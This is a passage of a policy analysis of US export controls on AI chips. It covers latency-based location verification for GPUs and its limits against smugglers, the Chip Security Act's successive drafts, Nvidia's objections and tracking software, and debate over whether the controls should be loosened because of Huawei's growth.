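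2. The chip signs the challenge with a private key that the manufacturer built into it. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes the key as unique to the chip and impossible to extract from it.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip answered.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

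For a round trip that takes time $t$, with signals moving at speed $v$, the greatest distance is

$$d_{\max} = \frac{v \times t}{2}$$

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of its speed in empty space.

Suppose a company says a certain chip is in its data centre near Singapore. A server in Singapore sends the chip a challenge and receives the signed reply within 5 milliseconds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 200 × 5 / 2 = 500 km away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 2 × 2,600 / 200 = 26 milliseconds.

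Replies take longer than the theoretical minimum because cables take detours, routers add delays and the chip needs time to sign. A chip at its declared location might therefore miss a 5-millisecond limit. The server could allow 10 milliseconds instead, and any chip that met that limit would still have to be within 1,000 km, less than half the distance to Shenzhen.

A fast reply can rule out that a chip is in China, but a slow one can't by itself show that the chip is there, because a nearby chip on a bad connection could also reply slowly.

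This also answers part of the most common technical criticism. Critics cited by CSIS say smugglers could fool the system with virtual private networks, proxies or artificial delays. All of these add time, so they can make a nearby chip look distant but can't make a chip in Shenzhen reply to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds. Even a straight radio link at the full speed of light would need about 17 milliseconds for the round trip. Delays are a bigger problem for the version that the Foundation for American Innovation describes, in which a dozen or more servers triangulate a chip's position, because a smuggler can shift the result by slowing some replies.

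A smuggler who obtained the key could still beat the test by having a machine near Singapore sign challenges on behalf of a chip in China. CSIS notes that the bill does not specify how to verify location if someone compromises the protected part of the chip. The scheme's security depends on that hardware, which smugglers would possess for as long as they liked.

Supporters also differ on how precisely the check would locate a chip. Fist expects a country-level location. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page of replies to critics from the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 km). That precision requires a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it. A country-level location is enough for Singapore but may not be near a border. Nanning, in southern China, is only about 330 km from Hanoi, so a 5-millisecond reply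 to a server in Hanoi could come from either city.

### Which cases a check would expose

The method works best in cases like the Malaysian shell company's. Once its 2,400 H100s had left for China, none could have answered a server near their declared location in time. Copied serial numbers and relabelled dummies would not have helped the smugglers, because a dummy has no key to sign a reply.

Most smuggled chips would probably not respond to the server, because their new owners would keep them from connecting to it. Legally held chips can also fail to respond. CSIS points out that many data centres have little or no connection to the internet, and that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once.

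A chip's silence is still a useful lead. Suppose exporters have sent a million chips abroad and smugglers have taken 50,000 of them. If all 50,000 go silent, along with 10 percent of the other 950,000, BIS has a list of 145,000 silent chips, about a third of them smuggled. An officer who picked chips at random from all those exported would find a smuggled one only 5 percent of the time. Picking from the list would make that nearly seven times as likely, although about two visits in three would still be to honest owners.

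Hsu's scheme would be harder to catch. He told Lenovo that his first batch was for an American user, so on paper there was no export. The bill's requirements apply to chips that leave the country, and a smuggler who hides an export will not register the chips for checks abroad. A check would help only if Nvidia put the software on every chip and somebody monitored the ones sold in the United States.

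Location checks cannot detect remote access or the handover of chips to a Chinese group's subsidiary in Malaysia, because the chips stay where they should be and respond to the checks in time. CSIS notes that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

That gap has become more important. Opening a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He named this alongside smuggling, but the two need different remedies, because a landmark server can't identify a cloud company's customers, though the company itself can.

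### What a check would cost

The estimated costs are low. CSIS puts the software update at under $1 million. A worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers, at about $25,000 each, would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is between 5 and 23 percent of BIS's enforcement budget as Grunewald and Fist reported it, and companies would presumably pay much of it. The network could cost even less, because a demonstration on H100s used servers that Google already rents out, according to Transformer.

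CSIS also lists costs that are harder to estimate, namely audits, plans for dealing with alerts, and coordination between a company's lawyers, engineers and sales staff. Designing a leading AI processor costs upwards of $500 million, so requiring designers to change the hardware would cost far more than a software update.

Step four of the argument therefore holds for a software check, but only for identifying the chips that fail it. Someone still has to visit the places where those chips should be and build a case if they are gone. If anything, a working system would give BIS's few officers more to do in its first year, because it would produce a long list of leads they don't have now.

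### The Chip Security Act and how it changed

Cotton's original text of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every controlled AI chip before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The bill does not specify a method, and allows software, firmware, hardware or a physical device.

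The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a longer and looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a supporter of the bill who says they have no legal experience, quotes that version's main clauses and compares them with the original. In June, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains the full text.

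| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification fitted to the chip | A mechanism that reliably shows whether the chip has gone to a "destination of concern", as far as practicable | The same, as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | A rule must require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not gone astray | A rule may require such a report |
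| Stronger mechanisms later | Study within one year; Commerce must then require what it finds appropriate within two more | Study within two years; Commerce may then require them within two more | As in March |

The biggest change is in what counts as a security mechanism. The June amendment lists four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic statements by an American-run company, or another that Commerce trusts, that all its chips are accounted for;
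- timed signals to a landmark server;
- anything else that Commerce thinks would show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

Commerce chooses among the options and may set different requirements for different regions and companies. Rehman also reads the March text as requiring only one of about four options.

Audits give offline data centres a way to comply, but they also bring back the weakness that the bill was supposed to fix. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that a company with notice of a visit can move incriminating machines. The smuggling cases support this objection, since smugglers used both the rented data centre and the dummy servers to satisfy visitors. If Commerce settled for scheduled audits everywhere, the law would require much the same inspections that smugglers have already beaten.

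The duty to report became stricter in one way and narrower in another. In the original, a company had to report only if it obtained credible information that something was wrong. Under the March text, a failed check would be enough, so a company could no longer avoid reporting by not asking questions. But the original also covered chips diverted to the wrong user, while the later texts cover illegal diversion to a destination of concern, which the June amendment defines as a country under an American arms embargo or any other that Commerce names. The original would have covered a chip that passed quietly from one Malaysian company to another, but the later texts may not.

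The June amendment also lacks two studies that Cotton had ordered, one on verifying workloads (what a chip is computing) and one on ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work. Workload checks might eventually have helped with remote access, which location checks can't detect.

Two additions protect the industry. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Commerce could also waive any requirement if it found that the requirement unduly burdened American competitiveness and was inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. To do so, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

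Rehman also complains that the committee text allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, though this was already true of Cotton's version. Rehman's point about timing is more persuasive, because stronger mechanisms would arrive about four years after the law took effect if Commerce used every deadline in the March text.

### Whether the industry can do it

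In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups asked the House to review feasibility fully before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

Foster says he heard something different in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing" but that their reaction to technical safeguards was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster co-leads the bill and is the only witness to these conversations who has spoken publicly, so his account alone would be weak evidence.

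The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia describing location software as "technically feasible to develop". In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported that Nvidia had built such software and shown it privately. By the end of November 2026, Nvidia's tool covered more than 100,000 chips. The March claim that the technology is "untested" is hard to maintain now that Nvidia, the association's most important member, runs a version of it.

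The association's doubts are stronger against the original 180-day timetable than against the later texts, which allow a year and do not require new hardware. CSIS reports that major design changes take two to three years, so 180 days would be impossible if the chips needed new hardware. But James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thinks the work could take as little as six months.

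Nobody has shown how well the system holds up against people who want to break it. Google tracks the chips in its own data centres, according to Reuters, and Nvidia's customers install its software knowingly. In both cases the owner wants the check to work. A smuggler with thousands of chips and a patient buyer has a strong reason to attack the key, the firmware or the server. The trade bodies wanted proof of the technology at "a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund rightly calls this a catch-22, because the companies oppose the deployment that would supply the proof. But an independent team could attack the system before Commerce relied on it, without a worldwide launch.

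### Backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia has objected to the idea on principle. In August 2025 it published a statement under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argued against putting backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system, or kill switches, which let someone disable a device remotely, in GPUs.

Checking a chip's location with a timed signal requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. A server sends the chip a number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay shows roughly how far away it could be. The exchange doesn't reveal what the chip is computing, and a chip that fails the test keeps working. Supporters therefore say Nvidia objected to something nobody had proposed.

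The basic requirement is a location check, but some proposals in the wider debate go further. Cotton's bill told Commerce to examine "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and a remote shutdown would be one such method. Foster told Reuters in May 2025 that he also wanted unlicensed chips to be unable to start up. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he plans a stricter bill in the new year, under which an advanced GPU would need a verified licence before it could connect. A company that sees location checks as a first step toward more intrusive controls can cite the plans of Foster, one of the bill's own leaders.

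The House amendment only partly addresses this fear. The CAIS Action Fund says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the wording is weaker. Nothing in the section may be construed to direct Commerce to require a mechanism, such as a kill switch, that hinders how a chip works. The amendment therefore would not order Commerce to require kill switches, but it would not prohibit them either.

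The group also overstates its case on privacy. It says location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report, but both the Senate bill and the June amendment would let Commerce itself verify the location and ownership of exported chips and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. The Heritage Foundation makes a narrower, sound claim that a timed check can confirm a location without sending any other data.

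The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location features would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that rely on the chips, and CSIS warns that any chip that "calls home" gives attackers another way in. Supporters reply that the chips already report their temperature and power use and can prove their identity to outside servers, so a location check would add little risk. The added risk would depend on the software. A program that only answers a signed challenge gives attackers less to exploit than one that accepts commands, which is a good reason to leave out shutdown features.

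### Beijing's summons over the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely, according to a news report that the security technologist Bruce Schneier reproduced in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). Its statement also referred to American lawmakers' call for tracking in exported chips (Fortune, 2025).

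The regulator had thus used a proposal for future chips to complain about a chip already on sale. Congress had passed no such law, and the regulator named none of the experts, so its complaint is poor evidence about what was in the chip.

Cotton's bill had only been introduced when it gave Beijing a reason, or at least an excuse, to discourage purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip, just after Washington had allowed sales to resume. For anyone who wants to sell more chips to China, this is a drawback of the bill. It is a smaller drawback for Cotton, who wants fewer advanced chips there. A location check would not have flagged an H20 in a Chinese data centre, because Nvidia was allowed to sell it there.

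### Trust in other countries

Buyers outside China matter more to the argument, because the checks are mainly meant for them. CSIS fears that governments in Asia, the Middle East and Europe will see American chips as a way to enforce American law and buy from other suppliers. It compares the Chip Security Act with the controversies over the F-35 fighter and the Clipper chip. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35, partly because its software gives the US control over the jet. The Clipper chip, which the US government backed in the 1990s, was an encryption device to which officials would have held keys. It met a backlash abroad, and foreign firms sold rival products by promising privacy.

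The comparisons to the F-35 and the Clipper chip fit a kill switch or a backdoor better than a location check based on a timed signal. F-35 buyers worry that Washington could stop the aircraft from working, and the Clipper chip would have let officials read private messages. A location check does neither, but foreign buyers may not distinguish between these mechanisms as clearly as engineers do, and Foster's plan for licensed GPUs would make the distinction harder to draw.

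Supporters respond to the concern about trust by arguing that a location check is less likely to drive customers away than a refusal to sell to their whole region, which is how they expect Washington to deal with smuggling if it can't tell where chips go. Cotton's bill includes "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries among its aims. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman, Brian Mast, similarly said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they won't reach China's military. Many supporters of stricter enforcement want to sell freely to Malaysia and not at all to China, and they see verification as the way to do both.

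However, the bill does not include the promised exchange of security checks for looser controls. Each version only asks Commerce to recommend where controls might become more flexible for chips with security mechanisms, so a Malaysian buyer who accepted the checks would get no right to a faster licence.

Buyers also have few alternatives. Transformer reported in 2025 that Huawei remained far behind American companies in quality and scale, and the CAIS Action Fund notes that China can't meet world demand. That limits how many customers could leave soon, even if they disliked the checks. This argument would weaken if Chinese chipmakers caught up.

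### Nvidia's own tracking software

Reuters reported in May 2025 that Nvidia had publicly claimed it could not track its chips after selling them. By December it had a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. Installing it was optional, so it was nearly useless against smugglers, who would decline to install it.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export compliance programmes. Neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States will have to use the Fleet Intelligence software. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that BIS uses the tool's records in its audits and that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after delivery. The software uses server data and communication delays to track GPUs, according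 to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This method is close to what Cotton had proposed eighteen months earlier.

CSIS had argued for voluntary verification. Firms that took part would get easier access to chips, and the government's standards institute would independently review the technology before any mandate. Nvidia's policy gives Congress a reason to try a voluntary approach first. The company can also change its software faster than Commerce can write a rule.

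But Nvidia could drop the requirement when the pressure eases. It announced the policy the day before its chief executive was due to face Congress over reports that its best chips had reached China. The policy also covers neoclouds, while many of the known smugglers were resellers, shell companies or supposed end users. Other chipmakers don't have to adopt a similar policy. A law could apply to all of them, and it would stop a dealer from choosing whichever supplier asked the fewest questions.

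## The case that the controls have failed and should be loosened

Opponents of the chip controls made three different arguments in 2025, and Nvidia used all three within about three months. The first was that hardly any chips were smuggled into China. The second was that some were, but buyers could do little with them without Nvidia's support. The third, which did not concern smuggling, was that the controls had failed because Chinese companies turned to Huawei. But if either of the first two is true, the controls are keeping useful American chips from Chinese developers fairly well, so only the Huawei argument gives a reason to sell China more.

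### Denials that chips leak

At the end of April 2025, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, called for tighter controls and described smugglers hiding chips in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packing them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" (Nolan, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, 2025).

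Jensen Huang also cited the weight of the hardware on 17 May, when he said there was no evidence of diversion. He told Droulers that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and that customers who want to keep buying "monitor themselves very carefully". In June David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said people talked as if smugglers could carry chips in a briefcase, but "these are server racks that are eight feet tall" (Alper 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, thought smuggling "probably gets more airtime than it should", according to The National (2025).

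The weight of Huang's two-ton system proves little about smuggling. That system holds 72 GPUs, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* reports that smugglers prefer servers with eight, which are easier to move. Alan Hao Hsu's first batch was bare circuit boards, which a courier flew to Singapore. A freight company that can deliver a rack to Malaysia can also deliver it from Malaysia to China. Huang's point about customers applies to a cloud company that hopes to buy from Nvidia for years, but not to a shell company set up for a single order.

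Sacks added that it was "very easy to basically verify" that the racks were where they should be. If so, the location checks in the Chip Security Act would cost the industry little. The same month, he warned in a television interview that China had become good at evading the controls, according to The Japan Times. He may have meant lawful workarounds as well as smuggling, since Tom's Hardware describes the remark as being about how savvily Chinese companies navigate the export laws.

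In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had obtained several thousand Blackwell chips through fake data centres in Southeast Asia. Smugglers allegedly built the centres, passed inspection, then dismantled them and shipped the servers to China. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no substantiation of such "phantom datacenters" and that the idea "seems far-fetched". The report relied on six unnamed sources, so caution was reasonable, but The Information had described a similar trick in Malaysia sixteen months earlier.

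Nvidia still called smuggling "a nonstarter" in the summer of 2026, after prosecutors had detained one of its employees on suspicion of falsifying business documents (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*). By December 2026, Huang was acknowledging that smugglers got chips into China.

### Smuggled chips without Nvidia's support

The Financial Times estimated that smuggling totalled $1 billion over three months. Nvidia did not dispute the figure in its reply of 24 July 2025, but said that data centres built from smuggled products were "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", because it services only authorised products (Export Compliance Daily 2025). Huang told shareholders something similar in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026).

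This is partly right, since parts fail often in a cluster of thousands of chips, and an owner who can't get repairs loses computing time. But smugglers' customers knew about the missing support and paid anyway. By June 2026 a server with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, cost about $1 million on China's grey market, nearly double the American list price. The Next Web attributes the rise to a crackdown by American and Taiwanese prosecutors. One would expect the price to rise if enforcement had begun to make smuggled chips scarce, and buyers would not pay double for hardware they couldn't run.

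A useful cluster does not have to be enormous. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on 2,048 H800s in two months, and The Information traced an order through Malaysia in 2024 for about 2,400 H100s, which are more capable chips. Leading developers now use far more chips than that, so the comparison is better evidence of what smuggling could do for a Chinese laboratory in early 2025 than of what it can do today.

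If Nvidia is right about support, each smuggled chip is less useful than a lawful one, and the controls hold China back more than the smuggling estimates suggest. That would be a reason to worry less about enforcement, but not a reason to sell China the same chips with full support, which would remove that disadvantage.

### Huawei as the reason for failure

Huang was talking about Chinese competitors when he called the controls "a failure" on 21 May 2025. He said the controls gave local companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster, according to Dyos. Buyers who could not get Nvidia's chips would take the "second best" option, as Vaid reported in *US export curbs on AI chips to China 'a failure'* (2025). Weeks earlier, Huang had told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "our absence will not stop demand".

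In the same remarks, Huang called the assumptions behind the AI Diffusion Rule "fundamentally flawed", according to RTHK's *Nvidia boss brands US chip curbs on China as 'failure'* (2025). The rule applied to most of the world, so someone could agree with Huang about selling to Malaysia or the Gulf and still want to keep the best chips out of China.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the administration's version of this argument on 15 July 2025, just after Nvidia announced that it would resume selling the H20 in China. He told CNBC that China was "more than capable of building their own" chips, so the United States should sell enough chips there that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Quartz), meaning the chips and software on which they build. The same day, Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said it was important to take market share from Huawei,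 according to Lowe's *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025).

Lutnick and Sacks did not want to abolish the controls. Lutnick offered China only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and wanted to keep "one step ahead of what they can build". In effect, he proposed a limit that would rise as Huawei improved. Huang went further in his interview with Droulers, calling limits on American technology around the world "precisely wrong".

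### The few who argued from smuggling

Huang and Sacks both based their case for loosening the controls on Huawei's growth, and both played down smuggling. Very few people argued that smuggling was itself a reason for the United States to sell China more chips.

An August 2025 commentary in UnHerd makes this case most directly. It calls the controls "porous", says Washington is unlikely ever to fully stop China acquiring advanced chips, and recommends easing the limits on chips while keeping those on the machines that make them. But it values the smuggling at only tens of millions of dollars, a month after the Financial Times had reported $1 billion. It gives more weight to China's drive for independence, so its argument would be almost the same if there were no smuggling.

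*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) used code published by the Chinese technology group Tencent to narrow down which chips had trained its Hunyuan-Large model. The training scripts used a communication library that runs only on Nvidia chips, which ruled out those of its rival AMD. They also used a number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and a feature that it reserves for data-centre chips. That left a few recent Nvidia chips, and Tencent's documentation named the H20, which was legal at the time.

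The restricted chips appeared in other projects. One model's documentation mentioned A100s, which Tencent could have bought before the controls, and a research paper linked to Tencent described experiments on eight H100s. Eight chips are weak evidence of a leak large enough to defeat the policy. Gupta and colleagues make a better case that good software let Tencent train a strong model on permitted hardware. They conclude that broad chip controls are ineffective, but they don't propose selling China better chips. They want the government to test what developers can achieve on limited hardware so it can track Chinese capabilities.

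Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) lists the black market and remote access as weaknesses of the controls, but says a more fundamental one is that scarcity pushes Chinese engineers to use computing power efficiently. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says large numbers of chips are probably being smuggled because they are "small and easily concealed", the opposite of what Huang and Sacks said. It calls the controls a short-term palliative but still says it is sensible to keep the most advanced technology from China, and it calls for public investment as well. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also starts with smuggling and goes on to recommend more controls, such as checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud.

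Other analysts who do not sell chips made the Huawei argument without relying on smuggling. James Lewis, who helped negotiate an international agreement on export controls, argued in CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, written under the Biden administration, that countries respond to controls by building replacements. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) adds that Huawei's phones and other devices are common in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, which would help it sell data-centre chips there once they were nearly as good as Nvidia's. The engineer Rakesh Kumar went furthest, arguing in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025) that advanced chips merely make AI cheaper and that China can save money elsewhere, for example on energy and engineers.

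| Who | View of smuggling | Main reason the controls fail | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, May 2025 | No evidence of it | Chinese rivals grow | Stop limiting American technology |
| Sacks, June and July 2025 | A small risk | Huawei gains customers | Sell older chips, not the best |
| Lutnick, July 2025 | Not part of the argument | China can build its own chips | Sell the "fourth best" |
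| CSIS (Lewis) | Chips are hard to restrict | Rivals build replacements | Sell chips but not the tools to make them |
| Gupta and colleagues, November 2024 | Chips leak by several routes | Better software makes up for weaker chips | Drop broad controls, monitor capabilities |
| Brookings, January 2025 | A "robust black market" | Scarcity encourages efficiency | More moderate controls |
| UnHerd, August 2025 | The controls are porous | China becomes independent | Ease chip controls, keep those on tools |
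| Brookings, August 2025 | Not mentioned | Huawei gains at home and abroad | Sell capable chips, not the best |
| Kumar, December 2025 | Not mentioned | China can cut costs elsewhere | Abandon the controls |
| CSIS (*Limits*), 2025 | Probably a large traffic | China becomes self-sufficient | Keep controls, invest more at home |
| Chatham House, April 2026 | Widespread and growing | AI progress depends less on chips | Add other kinds of control |

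### A stronger version of the argument

None of these people made the whole of the following case, but their arguments fit together:

1. The most determined buyers, such as military laboratories, get American chips anyway. They need relatively few and will pay a high price.
2. Ordinary Chinese companies need chips in bulk and buy them from Huawei. Money that would have paid for Nvidia's research pays for Huawei's.
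3. Those companies' developers write software for Huawei's chips, which makes the chips easier for the next customer to use.
4. Once the chips and software are good enough, Huawei sells both abroad. America loses revenue, and other countries build their AI on Chinese technology. Sacks said in June 2025 that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost".

The United States would then lose business without getting the military benefit, so it should sell China enough chips to keep ordinary buyers away from Huawei.

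The argument depends on the split between determined and ordinary buyers. Without it, the first two steps conflict, because a company that gets smuggled Nvidia chips has less need for Huawei's. Its developers also keep using Nvidia's software, and Nvidia has already received its money from the first, apparently lawful sale. If smuggling supplied about a third of China's AI computing power, which is Epoch AI's central estimate, it also kept a good deal of business from Huawei and so limited how much the controls could have built Huawei up.

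### How CUDA ties developers to Nvidia

The third step depends on software lock-in. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. AI developers usually write in a more general framework, which calls libraries that Nvidia has tuned for its own hardware. One of these libraries, NCCL, passes data between chips so that thousands can train a single model. It does not work on AMD's chips. Gupta and colleagues found it in Tencent's scripts. A laboratory that moves to Huawei's chips has to replace such libraries, rewrite its own specialised routines and find out why a model that used to train well now runs slowly or crashes.

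A temporary ban could have a lasting effect. Suppose a laboratory can get the computing it needs for $100 million with Nvidia's chips or $90 million with Huawei's, but rewriting its software for Huawei would cost another $30 million. It stays with Nvidia, because switching would bring the total to $120 million. Then Washington bans the sale of Nvidia's chips, and the laboratory has to pay for the rewriting. When the ban ends, Huawei is $10 million cheaper, so the laboratory stays with Huawei. If it has also published its new tools, the next laboratory can switch for less.

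If Huawei's computing instead costs $130 million because its chips are slower or break down more often, the laboratory goes back to Nvidia as soon as it can. Lock-in therefore matters most when the rival's chips are nearly as good as Nvidia's, and a ban does less lasting harm to Nvidia while the rival's chips are far behind.

DeepSeek's experience in 2025 looked more like the second case. It reportedly could not train its next model on Huawei's servers, so it returned to Nvidia's chips for training despite government pressure to use domestic ones, according to Tom's Hardware. It kept using Huawei's chips to run finished models, which is easier to move from one chip to another. But lock-in can be broken, as Zhipu, another Chinese company, had built its GLM-5 model entirely on domestic chips by February 2026, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration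 may be right* (2026).

Lutnick's plan also needed Beijing's cooperation. Chinese officials reportedly found his "addicted" remark insulting, and TechRadar links the remark to their decision to tighten restrictions on the H20. In December 2025, days after the president agreed to let China buy the H200, Sacks said, "They're rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg Government 2025, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*).

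To build its own chip industry, Beijing can admit just enough American chips to cover what domestic factories can't supply. Huawei would then sell everything it makes, and the American chips would add to China's total. American sales would weaken Huawei only if Beijing let Chinese companies freely choose which chips to buy.

### Repeal or repair

Simple arithmetic helps to separate the effect of leaks from the effect of Huawei. Let $W$ be the computing power that the controls stop American companies from selling to China. Smuggling brings back a share $d$ of it, and extra Chinese-made chips replace a share $s$. The controls then reduce China's computing power by

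$$W \times (1 - d - s)$$

If no chips leak, as Huang said on 17 May, $d$ is zero, and the controls still reduce China's computing power unless Chinese chips make up the whole shortfall. Huang did not think they could do that yet. In June 2025 he said that Nvidia's technology was "a generation ahead" of Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware. He could therefore call the controls a failure in the long run, but he would have to accept that they work in the meantime.

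The formula also shows why the amount of smuggling alone can't settle whether to loosen the controls. Suppose the controls withhold 100 units of computing and smugglers bring back 20. If Chinese chips replace another 30, the controls still deny China 50 units, and cutting smuggling to 5 would raise that to 65. If Chinese chips replace 75, the controls deny China only 5 units, and the same cut in smuggling would raise that to 20. Smuggling is equally large in both cases, but in the second a critic could reasonably say that even with much better enforcement, the controls would not justify the lost sales.

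Better enforcement might also send some of the smugglers' customers to Huawei. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how governments could regulate AI through chips, acknowledges that restrictions give China a stronger incentive to build a supply chain that doesn't depend on the United States. If Huawei replaced a third of the 15 units that inspectors stopped, the net reduction in China's supply would be 10 units.

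Chip smuggling is comparable to tax evasion. People evade every tax, and governments usually respond with more auditors, because the tax still brings in most of the money due. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) similarly argues that smugglers could get around any single check, but that each one adds to their burden.

The comparison with tax evasion leaves out the harm that comes from obeying the rule. Neither evaders nor honest taxpayers build up a rival treasury, but a Chinese company that obeys the export controls buys from Huawei and builds up a rival supplier. Part of the damage would therefore remain even if nobody smuggled anything. Such a company is more like a taxpayer who lawfully moves abroad, and a government that loses many taxpayers this way may well cut the rate instead of hiring more auditors. In these terms, smuggling is a reason for better enforcement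 and the move to Huawei is a reason for looser limits. People who cite smuggling as proof that the limits are too strict have confused the two.

Export controls that stop 90 percent of the chips might still let a weapons laboratory buy all it wants, whereas a tax that brings in 90 percent of what is due pays for about 90 percent of what the government planned.

The Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc, which the United States and its allies ran through a committee called CoCom, also leaked. Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling machines that it used to make quieter submarine propellers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for the controls on China, cites a historian's judgement that the embargo "probably" helped to delay Soviet military technology, and a Pentagon official who thought in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American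 lead of two to five years in electronics. A leaky embargo can therefore be worth having. But the study argues that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not make good use of the technology it obtained, whereas Chinese companies can make good use of what they obtain.

In CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, Lewis writes that Washington responded to the same milling machine case with very tight controls on American toolmakers, and that most of them went out of business. If he is right that the controls were responsible, the attempt to repair the embargo destroyed most of an American industry, but he gives no figures that would separate the effect of the controls from that of foreign competition.

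### What each side says to the other

Supporters of looser controls can accept that the controls slow China today. But a delay of a few years may be worth little if Chinese industry ends up no longer needing American chips, because Washington would then have nothing left to withhold. UnHerd describes easing the controls as a bet that keeping China dependent is safer than pushing it to become self-reliant.

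Their opponents reply that China wanted to be self-reliant long before the controls. In a spring 2026 rebuttal, the Asia Society dates the effort to 2014. It also argues that selling Nvidia chips to Chinese laboratories would free Huawei's scarce chips for export, which would hasten the spread of Huawei abroad that Sacks wanted to prevent. Whether it would depends on how many chips Huawei can make and how badly Chinese companies want Huawei's chips.

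DeepSeek's success is the most commonly cited evidence that China doesn't need the chips. Its engineers got a lot out of limited hardware, but more efficient methods also make each additional chip more productive, so having more chips is still valuable. According to the Asia Society, Zhipu had to cap new daily subscriptions to its coding service at 20 percent of the earlier number because its servers could not keep up with demand. FDD (2025), the think tank behind FDD Action, adds that the controls were meant to slow and reduce China's progress, so one good Chinese model doesn't prove that they failed. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) also rejects the argument that DeepSeek's efficiency justifies lifting the controls.

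The February 2026 Brookings commentary's support for looser controls depended on how close AI was to superintelligence. It said a blockade of the best chips might make sense if AI was close, but progress seemed to have reached a plateau. AI has advanced very quickly since then, so the same reasoning now favours stricter controls.

### Who stands to gain

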